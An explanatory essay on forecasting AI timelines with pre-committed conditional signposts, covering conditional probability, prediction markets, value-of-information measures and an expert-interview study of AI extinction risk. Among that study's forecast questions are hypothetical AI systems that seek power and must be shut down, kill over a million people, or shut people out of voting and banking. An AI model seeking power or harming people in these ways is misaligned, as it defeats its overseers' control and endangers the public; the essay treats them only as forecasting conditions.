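# Setting concrete conditional signposts for AI timelines in advance

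## What it means to set a signpost before the evidence arrives

In forecasting about artificial intelligence (AI), a signpost is an observable event that a forecaster chooses in advance, stating how its occurrence or absence will change a forecast of when far more powerful AI will arrive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano set one in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. If one did, he wrote, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

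### AI timelines and why they are hard to test

"Transformative AI" has no agreed definition. The research group Convergence Analysis uses the term loosely for AI capable enough to change society at least as much as the industrial and agricultural revolutions did. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI, or another named level of AI, arrives.

These distributions tend to be very wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is known for expecting AI soon. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet he gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. His median, the year by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2030, and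 he leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord's own forecast is wider. It is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years.

Waiting to see when transformative AI arrives is a slow way to test forecasts like these. If one forecaster gives it a 20% chance of arriving within five years and another gives it 50%, then the first puts 80% on it not arriving in that time and the second puts 50%. Five years without it would therefore favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.6. The arrival may also be hard to recognise. Ord compares artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from below but cannot agree on when they walked into it. The computer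 scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that people may not know whether anyone has built AGI even after the fact.

In the meantime, people mostly look to each new model for hints after its release. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that the model landed almost exactly where past trendlines pointed. In *GPT-5 hot take*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted good progress on many fronts but saw no sign of the huge leap that people had long expected. Both descriptions can be true. People who expected steady progress and people who expected the hype to fail could each take the release as confirmation.

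Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their work surged after GPT-5. They expect slow change because businesses and institutions absorb technology slowly, however fast the models improve. On that view, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their forecast. An event can be a signpost only for someone whose forecast depends on it, and that dependence is much easier to establish before the event than after.

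### Why the commitment comes first

One reason to set a signpost in advance is that people misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied forecasts of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. According to Bernstein's *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016), they asked people to rate how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao, and after the visits asked them to recall those ratings. People who had thought the meeting unlikely remembered having thought it likely. The essay *Hindsight bias* quotes Fischhoff's 1982 conclusion that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them put their beliefs to "inordinately weak tests" and so find little reason to change them. Likewise, a forecaster who remembers having half expected a new AI model will see no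 reason to revise their timeline when it arrives.

The other reason to set signposts in advance is to guard against selective use of evidence. Dozens of things happen in AI every year, and a person with a settled view can pick the ones that suit it. Scientists face a similar problem when they form a hypothesis from a set of data and then "test" it on the same data, which *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* (2024) describes as circular. Their remedy is preregistration, and signposts apply the same discipline to forecasts. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes how researchers specify the design and analysis of a study, post the plan in a public repository before they see any outcomes, and then report every analysis they planned. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) points out that a success is worth more when the claim is more specific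 and falsifiable.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) argues that statistical inference can be valid without preregistration. Similarly, an event bears on a timeline to the same degree whether or not anyone wrote about it first, and a forecaster with perfect memory and no stake in the answer could work out its significance later. But few forecasters fit that description, and outsiders can't tell which ones do. A dated public statement lets outsiders check a forecaster's later interpretation against what they said beforehand.

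### The five parts of a signpost

A complete signpost has an event, a deadline, a resolver (the person or body that decides whether the event happened), the probability that the forecaster gives the event, and the change that the forecaster promises to make in the timeline forecast. Here is an invented one:

"By 31 December 2028, an AI system will have run a shop at a profit for twelve months in a row, with no human making business decisions. An accounting firm, named here, will use the books and the message logs to decide whether this happened. I give this a 20% chance. My probability of transformative AI by 2040 is now 30%. I will raise it to 50% if this happens and lower it to 25% if it does not."

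| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A year of profit with no human making business decisions | "AI gets good at business" fits many demonstrations, and the forecaster can choose among them later |
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 | Failure never counts, because the shop may always succeed next year |
| Resolver | The named accounting firm | Forecaster and critics argue over whether an employee's call to a supplier was a business decision |
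| Probability | 20% | Nobody can tell whether success surprised the forecaster, and nobody can score the forecast |
| Promised change | From 30% to 50%, or to 25% | Everyone agrees that the shop made money, and no one has to revise a timeline |

### Conditional probability and odds

The promised change is a pair of conditional probabilities. Forecasters often write U for the distant outcome (the "ultimate question") and c for the nearer event that bears on it (the "crux"). P(U|c) is the probability of U given that c happens. In the example, U is transformative AI by 2040 and c is the profitable shop.

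Picture a hundred equally likely futures. The shop succeeds in 20 of them, and half of those, 10, also contain transformative AI by 2040. It fails in the other 80, and a quarter of those, 20, contain it. That makes 30 futures in all, which is why today's forecast has to be 30%:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30

A forecaster who promised to rise to 50% on success and stay at 30% on failure would be inconsistent, because with a 20% chance of success those figures average 34%. If success would raise the forecast, failure has to lower it. Such inconsistencies are common and can be useful. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), by Molly, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, describes an imaginary expert who starts with 10% for U. The expert then estimates how likely a nearer, related event is and what U's probability would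 be with and without it. These answers imply 13%, so thinking through the nearer event has changed the expert's mind about U before anything has happened.

The event's probability also limits how large an update a forecaster can promise. Suppose the forecaster thought the shop 95% likely to succeed. It would then succeed in 95 of the hundred futures, and at most 30 of those could contain transformative AI by 2040, so success could raise the forecast only from 30% to just under 32%. When a forecaster already expects an event, its happening can't change the forecast much, though its failure might change it a lot.

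Odds express a probability as a ratio of chances for to chances against: 20% is 1:4, 50% is 1:1 and 75% is 3:1. They are convenient because they separate the strength of the evidence from the opinion a person started with. Among the 30 futures with transformative AI by 2040, the shop succeeds in 10, or one in three. Among the 70 without it, the shop also succeeds in 10, or one in seven. Success is therefore 7/3 times as probable if transformative AI is coming by 2040 as it is otherwise. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new ones:

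3:7 × 7/3 = 1:1, or 50%

A sceptic who began at 10% (odds of 1:9) and accepted the same likelihood ratio would arrive at 7:27, about 21%. The two forecasters would agree on how strong the shop's evidence was and still hold very different timelines.

### Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and resolution

A forecasting platform such as Metaculus publishes questions with written criteria and a closing date. Users enter probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast. After the deadline, someone resolves the question by applying the criteria and declaring the answer, and the site can then score each forecaster. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.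 Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Prediction markets replace the score with a payment. In the simplest design, a "Yes" contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, while a "No" contract does the reverse. A Yes price of 40 cents implies roughly a 40% chance. Someone who believes the chance is 20% can buy No for 60 cents and expect to get back 80 cents on average, and buying No pushes the Yes price down. The resolution criteria determine who gets paid, so traders have a financial stake in how they are worded.

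Markets of this kind can misprice distant events. Suppose a contract that resolves in ten years has a Yes price of 30 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 25%. The No contract costs 70 cents and is worth 75 to the trader, a gain of about 7% over a decade. Most people have better uses for the money, so the price can stay wrong. The problem arose as soon as a user of Manifold, a site whose users trade in its own currency, opened a market on Christiano's Olympiad question. One trader pushed the price from 58% down to 40%, called it a steal, and complained in the comments under Christiano's post that the stake would be stuck for years. The reply listed possible remedies, including small interest-free loans and side markets on what the price would be on a nearer date, such as 1 April 2022. The market eventually resolved Yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

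A question about 2028 suffers much less from this than one about 2040, and it can be scored while the people who answered it still remember their reasons. But an ordinary platform question or market specifies only an event, a deadline, a resolver and a probability. It doesn't commit forecasters to anything else. Ord reproduces a chart on which the average Metaculus forecast of the time remaining until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The chart doesn't show which events the forecasters had said beforehand would change their minds that much.

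### Plain forecasts and indicators chosen afterwards

A plain forecast, unlike a signpost, includes no promise to change one's timeline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a large recurring survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. We can later judge whether 60% was sensible, but the forecast alone does not commit any expert to a different timeline if such a proof appears in 2030.

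An indicator chosen after the fact has the opposite problem, because the timeline moves but nobody committed beforehand to letting that evidence move it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts regularly. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Part of the forecast depends on the length of task, in human working time, that an AI must complete with 80% reliability to qualify. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of that requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He may well have been right, and the project publishes its reasons, which many forecasters don't do. But a reader still can't tell whether a disappointing Opus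 4.6 would have led him to lengthen the requirement by as much.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) sorts the year's evidence into seven exhibits and says that its effect on a timeline "depends on what you were personally predicting". His own timeline shortened by about a year. He had an earlier statement to compare his new view with, since he had said on record in January that fully automated AI research in 2027 would shock him. In July he called it imaginable. But he had not said in January which developments would change his view.

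Most published signposts don't commit the forecaster to a particular change in forecast, and many lack other parts too. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) offers one of the more careful lists. By AGI he means AI that could take over more than 95% of the economy's work from people at a competitive cost. He describes a slow path and a fast one, then lists what the public should be able to see on the fast path. Spending on data centres would keep growing geometrically, AI agents would spread widely, and at least one fundamentally new technique would appear each year, preferably one that allows continuous learning. If AGI is only a few years off, he wrote, many of these should advance a great deal in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026. He attached no probabilities, named no one to judge, and did not say how far his own forecast would move.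 By mid-2026 Wiblin could point to agents in wide use and perhaps $600 billion of AI investment for the year, but he also reported seeing no progress on continual learning. Newman's list has no rule for combining these results, so a reader could still use it to support either timeline.

Wiblin mentions one signpost in passing. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real businesses, has put AI managers in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, and both were losing money when he wrote. He says it would be "a really big update" towards AGI being close if they ever made a profit and competed successfully with human managers. He doesn't give a date by which this would have to happen or say how much his estimate would change.

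## Conditional questions and the value of their answers

A signpost commits a forecaster to two conditional probabilities, one for U if c happens and one for U if it doesn't. Forecasting platforms can collect such pairs from many people. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (Metaculus, 2023) describes how Metaculus does this. A user picks two existing yes-or-no questions and makes one the parent (c) and the other the child (U). Forecasters then answer the child question twice, once assuming the parent event happens and once assuming it doesn't. In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's Bing would have 5% of the search engine market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Metaculus users gave Alphabet's fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't.

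Once the parent question resolves, Metaculus scores only the forecasts on the branch that came true. It annuls the other branch, so forecasts there don't affect anyone's score. Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* paired that condition with the date of AGI. Its 15 forecasters gave May 2030 if three labs constrained capabilities and April 2028 if they didn't. The condition resolved No, so the site annulled the 2030 forecast. A conditional question can therefore show fairly quickly which forecast will count, but the accuracy of the 2028 forecast won't be known until the AGI question resolves.

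Conditional markets instead refund bets when the condition isn't met. The blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, imagines a bet on whether carbon dioxide emissions will rise over ten years if a climate treaty becomes law. One person stakes $9 on a rise and another stakes $1 against it. If the treaty becomes law, the winner takes the other's stake, and if it doesn't, both get their money back. Because neither bettor can lose money if the treaty doesn't become law, odds of 9:1 imply a 90% chance that emissions will rise if it does.

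Conditional questions can also reveal disagreements that ordinary questions miss. Suppose two forecasters both give some event a 30% chance and both give transformative AI by 2040 a 40% chance. If the event happened, one would raise the AI forecast to 60% and the other would stay at 40%. They would appear to agree if asked only the two separate questions, but the event is a signpost only for the first forecaster.

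### Working out the missing branch

P(U), P(c) and P(U|c) together determine P(U|not c). As with the invented shop, P(U) must equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chances of c and not c. This rule is called the coherence identity. Dynomight applies it to a real market from 2022, where traders gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Traders in other markets gave a 5% chance of the declaration and a 6% chance of a launch overall. Out of 1,000 futures, 50 have a no-fly zone and 60 have a launch. Nine of the launches occur in futures with a no-fly zone. The other 51 fall among the remaining 950 futures, so the chance of a launch without a no-fly zone is about 5.4%.

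The identity also rules out answers in which P(c) × P(U|c) exceeds P(U), since the futures that contain both events are only some of the futures that contain U. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues built this check into a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute (*Conditional Trees*, 2024), and the software prompted people to revise answers that failed it. Molly prefers to keep inconsistent answers, as a sign that c is informative. That seems right while a forecaster is still searching for signposts, but in a published signpost, an inconsistency leaves readers unsure which number to hold the forecaster to.

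### Why correlation is enough

Dynomight's essay mainly warns people who want to use conditional markets for decisions. A no-fly zone might make a nuclear launch more likely by bringing NATO and Russian planes into combat. Or it might have no effect itself and only reveal that NATO's leaders are aggressive and likely to take other risks. The market price would be the same either way. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a later essay by the same writer, distinguishes P(A|B), the chance of A if you observe B, from P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if you bring B about. The market gives P(A|B), but anyone deciding whether to declare the no-fly zone needs P(A|do(B)).

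The first number is the right one for a signpost. Rapid progress in machine reasoning could lead to both a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and transformative AI, so seeing one would be a reason to expect the other, even though the medal would not bring about transformative AI. Metaculus accepts a shared cause like this as the basis for a good conditional pair, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their forecasts to be causal.

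The question about the three labs can be read in both ways. A forecaster who saw three labs hold back could reasonably have moved their AGI date from 2028 towards 2030. But a government deciding whether to force labs to hold back could not assume that doing so would delay AGI by two years, because labs may restrain themselves mostly when progress is already slow and they would lose little by pausing.

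Correlation can also be misleading if someone brings about the event on purpose. For example, an AI company could design a system for one particular shop and quietly send it customers. The shop might then make a profit even if the system lacked the general competence that the profit was supposed to indicate. An event can also be correlated with U partly because it is part of U, so Molly rules out any c whose measurement criteria overlap with those of U.

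### Why unlikely branches get little effort

Annulling a conditional question when its condition fails gives forecasters less reason to think hard about questions whose conditions will probably fail. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if transformative AI arrives by 2040, with a refund unless some event happens first. If it trades at 60 cents, a trader who thinks it is worth 95 cents would expect an average profit of 10.5 cents when the event has a 30% chance of happening. When the event has a 2% chance, the expected profit falls to 0.7 cents, and the trader's money is tied up until the probable refund. On a site without money, forecasters still spend time, and an hour spent on the question with the 2% condition has only a 2% chance of affecting their score.

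*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) analyses markets in which somebody chooses an action after seeing a forecast for each option. In principle, with suitable scoring, forecasters do best by telling the truth as long as every option has some chance of being chosen, however small. But a small chance gives them little reason to do much research. Dynomight suggests compensating by raising the stakes, so that a bet with a one-in-ten chance of going ahead would be ten times as large. For a signpost with a 2% chance of being reached, the stakes would have to be fifty times as large, and the bettors would need to have that money available. Even then, forecasts conditional on that signpost could be tested only once in fifty tries, so it would take a very long time to learn whether anyone makes such forecasts well.

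Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) tried to attract effort another way, through a 14-month tournament with a new conditional question each week. Participants forecast both branches. A tournament can reward people for attending to conditional questions in general, but they still earn nothing for an annulled branch.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

An event can be a poor signpost because it would hardly change the forecast or because it will almost certainly not happen. McCaslin and colleagues, who used the measure to rank questions drawn from expert interviews, combine both considerations in the value of information (VOI): how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their probability for U. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a yes-or-no question is

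KL(p‖q) = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here q is the old forecast and p is the new one. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. KL is then the average improvement in score from using p instead of q, if p is correct. It is zero when the two forecasts are equal. With base-2 logarithms, KL is measured in bits, and learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit.

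VOI takes the divergence on each branch and weights it by the chance of ending up there:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c)‖P(U))

The most valuable thing a forecaster could learn is the answer to U itself. The value of that is the entropy of U, a measure of the forecaster's total uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − P(not U) × log₂ P(not U)

Dividing VOI by H(U) gives the percent of maximum (POM), the share of the uncertainty about U that the forecaster expects the answer to remove. POM allows comparison between forecasters whose initial probabilities for U differ widely. Someone who gives U a one-in-a-million chance can expect to gain at most about 0.00002 bits from any discovery, so every question would look worthless to them if measured in bits.

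Now take a forecaster with P(U) = 0.40 and two candidate signposts. The mild one has a 30% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 60%. The coherence identity gives the other branch: (0.40 − 0.30 × 0.60) / 0.70 = 0.314. So the event happening would be worth

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.6) = 0.117 bits

and its failure, by the same formula, 0.023 bits. Weighting these by 0.30 and 0.70 gives a VOI of 0.051 bits. The entropy of U at 40% is 0.971 bits, which makes this 5.3% of the maximum.

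The dramatic signpost would raise the forecast all the way to 95%, but it has only a 2% chance of happening.

| | Mild event | Dramatic event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 30% | 2% |
| Forecast of U if it happens | 60% | 95% |
| Forecast of U if it doesn't | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Divergence if it happens | 0.117 bits | 1.006 bits |
| Divergence if it doesn't | 0.023 bits | 0.0004 bits |
| VOI | 0.051 bits | 0.021 bits |
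| Percent of maximum | 5.3% | 2.1% |

The forecaster would learn almost nine times as much if the dramatic event happened as if the mild one did, but the dramatic event is fifteen times less likely. There is a 98% chance that it won't happen, in which case the forecaster would move only from 40% to 39%. If the mild event didn't happen, they would move to 31%, and that possibility accounts for nearly a third of the mild event's value. The dramatic event would need a probability of almost 5% to be as valuable as the mild one.

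So a good signpost needs a real chance of going either way, and both outcomes should matter. But McCaslin and colleagues noticed that the experts they interviewed tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and thought their own interviewing might have encouraged this. Christiano's Olympiad signpost has some of the same weakness. He gave the event an 8% chance, and it would raise his forecast from 25% to 40%, so the signpost was worth about 0.007 bits to him, or 0.8% of his maximum. The invented shop's signpost, at 20%, was worth 3.7%.

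These values are specific to one forecaster and come from conditional forecasts that nobody has yet tested. Someone who is wrong about P(U|c) will get the VOI wrong too. VOI also leaves out what people would do with the answer. A government might sensibly watch for a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening because early warning would save lives. VOI differs from the likelihood ratio and from the value of discrimination, which measures how far an answer would reduce a disagreement between two people.

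Anyone reproducing the figures with Molly's published code will get 0.015 for the mild event, because the code labels its result as bits but uses base-10 logarithms. The percentage of maximum is still 5.3% if the entropy is also calculated in base 10.

### From AI progress to its consequences

Signposts link a nearer event to the probability of transformative AI. Conditional forecasts can also assume a level of AI and estimate what would follow. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate generalist forecasters and the American public. They described three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that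 take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. Respondents gave a probability to each scenario and then forecast the American economy under each.

Without any assumption about AI, the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress an average probability of 61.4%, yet under the rapid scenario they forecast growth of only 3.5%, with labour force participation falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts as a whole forecast growth of around 4% in that scenario. Those would be large changes, but the United States had similar growth after the Second World War.

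The choice of signposts therefore depends on how U is defined. If U means economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution, an economist who holds these views could watch AI surpass people at most tasks and still not raise P(U) very much. If U means AI with the capability to cause such change, the same evidence might bring P(U) close to 1. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagree about how fast it will come. Another test of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved. Better signposts for it would be later economic effects, such as a rise in productivity in industries that had adopted AI heavily.

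But the scenarios would be hard to use as conditions for scored forecasts. Each covers research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics together, and respondents had to choose the one that fitted best overall. If software advanced rapidly and robots slowly, people could disagree about which scenario had happened, and so about which growth forecasts to score.

### When people divide the world into different variables

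A forecaster who expects software and robotics to advance separately has a more general complaint, that a shared list of conditions assumes everyone thinks in terms of the same variables. Molly argues that people often disagree because they use different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to understand the world. In the post's example, Arjun thinks in terms of institutional competence, so he expects a government that handles one crisis well to handle the next one well too. Bernice treats the two crises separately. A questionnaire that asks about each crisis gives Bernice two useful signposts, but for Arjun the second nearly repeats the first.

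VOI doesn't show this when a survey calculates it one question at a time. Suppose each of two questions is worth 0.051 bits to both Arjun and Bernice. If Arjun is sure the two answers will match, the pair is still worth only 0.051 bits to him, so adding the scores would double-count his evidence. If Bernice thinks the answers are independent, the pair is worth at least 0.102 bits to her. A common list of questions might also leave out the variable Arjun cares about most, and then low scores would show only that he had been asked the wrong questions.

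Molly's remedy is for each person to write their own set of questions and then forecast on the other's. Arjun and Bernice could then see whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how relevant the events are to U, or how closely the events are correlated. Each might also find something in the other's set that they had overlooked. This takes more work than giving everyone the same questionnaire, and it makes averages across a large group harder to interpret, but those drawbacks seem acceptable for two people trying to locate a disagreement.

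The evidence for the approach is thin so far. At Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference, Molly and Rajashree Agrawal ran a session in which half the room wrote intermediate questions for a hard long-range question and the other half judged them by making forecasts. The judges also rated questions from a version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, that the organisers had trained for the task, without knowing which questions came from the model. On average, the model's questions scored as more informative than the people's. Molly calls it a very small tournament. It compared how well people and the model wrote useful questions, and did not test whether forecasting on each other's questions helps people understand why they disagree.

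## Conditional trees built from expert interviews

Experts in a field often have little practice writing forecasting questions, so between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tried dividing the work. AI experts proposed events in interviews, a team of writers turned the events into questions, and forecasters rated how informative the answers would be. The goal was to build a conditional tree, a diagram in which each fork is an event that may or may not happen and each branch ends in a probability for the ultimate question. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, rather than when transformative AI would arrive. They defined AI-caused extinction as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

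### From an interview to a written question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record of forecasting short-range questions, one-to-one for about an hour each. They wanted a mix of views on how soon AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. But they recruited through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%. They included the superforecasters partly to represent lower estimates.

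Each interviewee first gave their probability of extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked which event with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 would raise that probability the most. After some brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best candidate or combined several, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming that it happened. They then did the same for 2050 and 2070, so that the events formed a path of growing danger. Those dates were too late for people who expected AI soon, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own. On average, each event multiplied the interviewee's estimate by 1.9.

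One interviewee, labelled CX in the study, described a path that starts with AI systems locking many people out of some important part of life by 2030, for instance through a blacklist, and the authorities responding badly. By 2050, AI systems have caused deaths in the physical world, and the authorities again respond badly. By 2070, there is still no aligned AGI, meaning AGI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend.

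The interviews produced 75 questions, although the published list marks about fifteen entries as not completed. Any of five alternatives would count as CX's 2030 event. In one, AI systems keep at least 5% of a liberal democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. In another, AI systems restrict internet access for more than 10% of a country's population for at least three months.

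The experts who later rated this question thought that the event would nearly double the risk of extinction. A reader of the summary post was surprised, because such a "warning shot" might also frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast on each event, and that these experts might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a useful reaction. CX had already dealt with the objection by making a poor response part of the event, but the writers left that condition out of the finished question. Rewriting an event so that a third party can judge it can easily remove what made it informative.

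### Filtering and rating

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each question. Five people who had worked closely with such experts stood in for the experts at this stage and tried to answer as they would. McCaslin and colleagues then kept 11 questions and added two popular ones from Metaculus. Most of the 11 had done well in some respect, but the researchers drew two at random from the questions that both groups had placed in the bottom half, to check whether the filter worked.

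The same eight superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions. Eleven experts answered shorter surveys of three or six questions. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 0.25% chance and the experts gave it 16.8%. In a follow-up survey, seven of the superforecasters rated eight more popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold, along with two interview questions that the researchers had filtered out.

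### A tree with sixteen endings

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the researchers also asked the superforecasters about four events in combination. Seven respondents gave a probability for each of the sixteen possible sets of yes-or-no answers, adding up to 100%. They then estimated the probability of extinction if each set came true. The researchers showed each person the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied.

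A simplified version of the resulting tree starts from a 0.94% chance of extinction and has two forks. The first is whether a panel of biologists concludes by 2030 that a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction is likely to become possible, and perhaps cheap, within 70 years. The second is whether AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050, without any human intending it and without a response that much reduces the risk of a repeat. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen, in which case they would raise the chance of extinction to 6.21%. If neither happened, they would lower it from 0.94% to a little under 0.5%. The branch on which both happen contains nearly a fifth of all the extinction risk in the tree.

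The full tree adds CX's 2030 event and a question about whether developers will have to shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power. If all four events happened, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate by 10.7, to about 10%. If none did, they would multiply it by 0.3.

The tree starts from 0.94% rather than the earlier 0.25% largely because two forecasters raised their estimates between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either the news or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios could explain this. The group's average nearly quadrupled, a larger rise than these forecasters expected after most of the events they had rated.

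### Which questions scored highest

The table gives each question's average percent of maximum (POM), with extinction as the ultimate question.

| Question | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interview | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, travel or the like, by 2030 | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
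| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power, by 2050 | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | Interview | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the alignment of superintelligence, by mid-2027 | Platform | 0.28% | Not asked |
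| An AI passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| A machine matches graduate students in a broad two-hour exam, before 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |

For the superforecasters, nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from platforms, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). The later interview questions were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Much of the later advantage came from the top question. Without it, the average for later interview questions drops from about 1.6% to 0.6%, less than five times the platform average.

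The comparison is also biased towards the interview questions. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, and several have little to do with extinction, such as whether an AI will make a good feature film from a prompt. Most of the interview questions had already passed a filter for informativeness that relied partly on the same superforecasters. The two that the researchers drew at random from the bottom half scored only 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the platform questions. So part of the ninefold advantage probably came from choosing the best of 75 questions. Filtering 75 platform questions in the same way might produce some good ones too.

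### How far one opinion could carry a question

With eight raters, one person can decide the ranking. The question about people being shut out of voting or banking averaged 3.55% because one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%. This person thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Three of the other seven would not have changed their forecasts, and one would have lowered theirs. Without the 25% rating, the average is about 0.5%. The top question, about a million deaths, also ranked first because of one person's high rating. The researchers had dropped it at the filter, where they ranked questions by the superforecasters' median rating, which an outlier hardly affects, but the final ranking used the mean.

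McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean by arguing that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable, but this person's view was not stable. Two months earlier, in the quick round, the same person's answers to the identically worded question gave it a rating of 1.8%. Across the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' quick and careful ratings had almost no correlation (0.03). Every quick rating of the deep learning revenue question was zero, but it later ranked second among the 2030 questions. Ratings of the questions about later years were much more stable. Even so, after correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between any two questions in the main survey, for either group.

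The filter poorly predicted which questions the experts would find informative. On the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings correlated strongly and negatively with the experts' ratings. One of the two questions picked at random from the bottom half was whether AI systems would be buying goods and services on their own by 2030. It ranked second among the seven 2030 questions that the experts rated, though it ranked seventh of all 13 and only four experts rated it. Some of the 60 or so discarded questions might well have rated higher than the ones that were kept.

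The interviewees' preference for dramatic events also affected the results. Events were supposed to be at least 10% likely, but whether an event qualified could depend on whose probability was used, because the experts generally thought the proposed events more likely than the superforecasters did. For example, the experts gave the 2030 event about voting and banking a 37% chance, while the superforecasters gave it 16%. The superforecasters gave the event involving a million deaths only 6%, which is below the threshold. The researchers later wondered whether the threshold should have been higher, since interviewees may have treated 10% as a target.

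### Replacing extinction with an arrival date

These rankings are of little use for choosing signposts for AI timelines. On the exam question, the superforecasters gave a machine a 53% chance of matching graduate students before 2040, but on average that result would not have changed their forecast of extinction. They could expect very capable AI and still think that people would control it. For someone forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, the same result could be among the most informative on the list.

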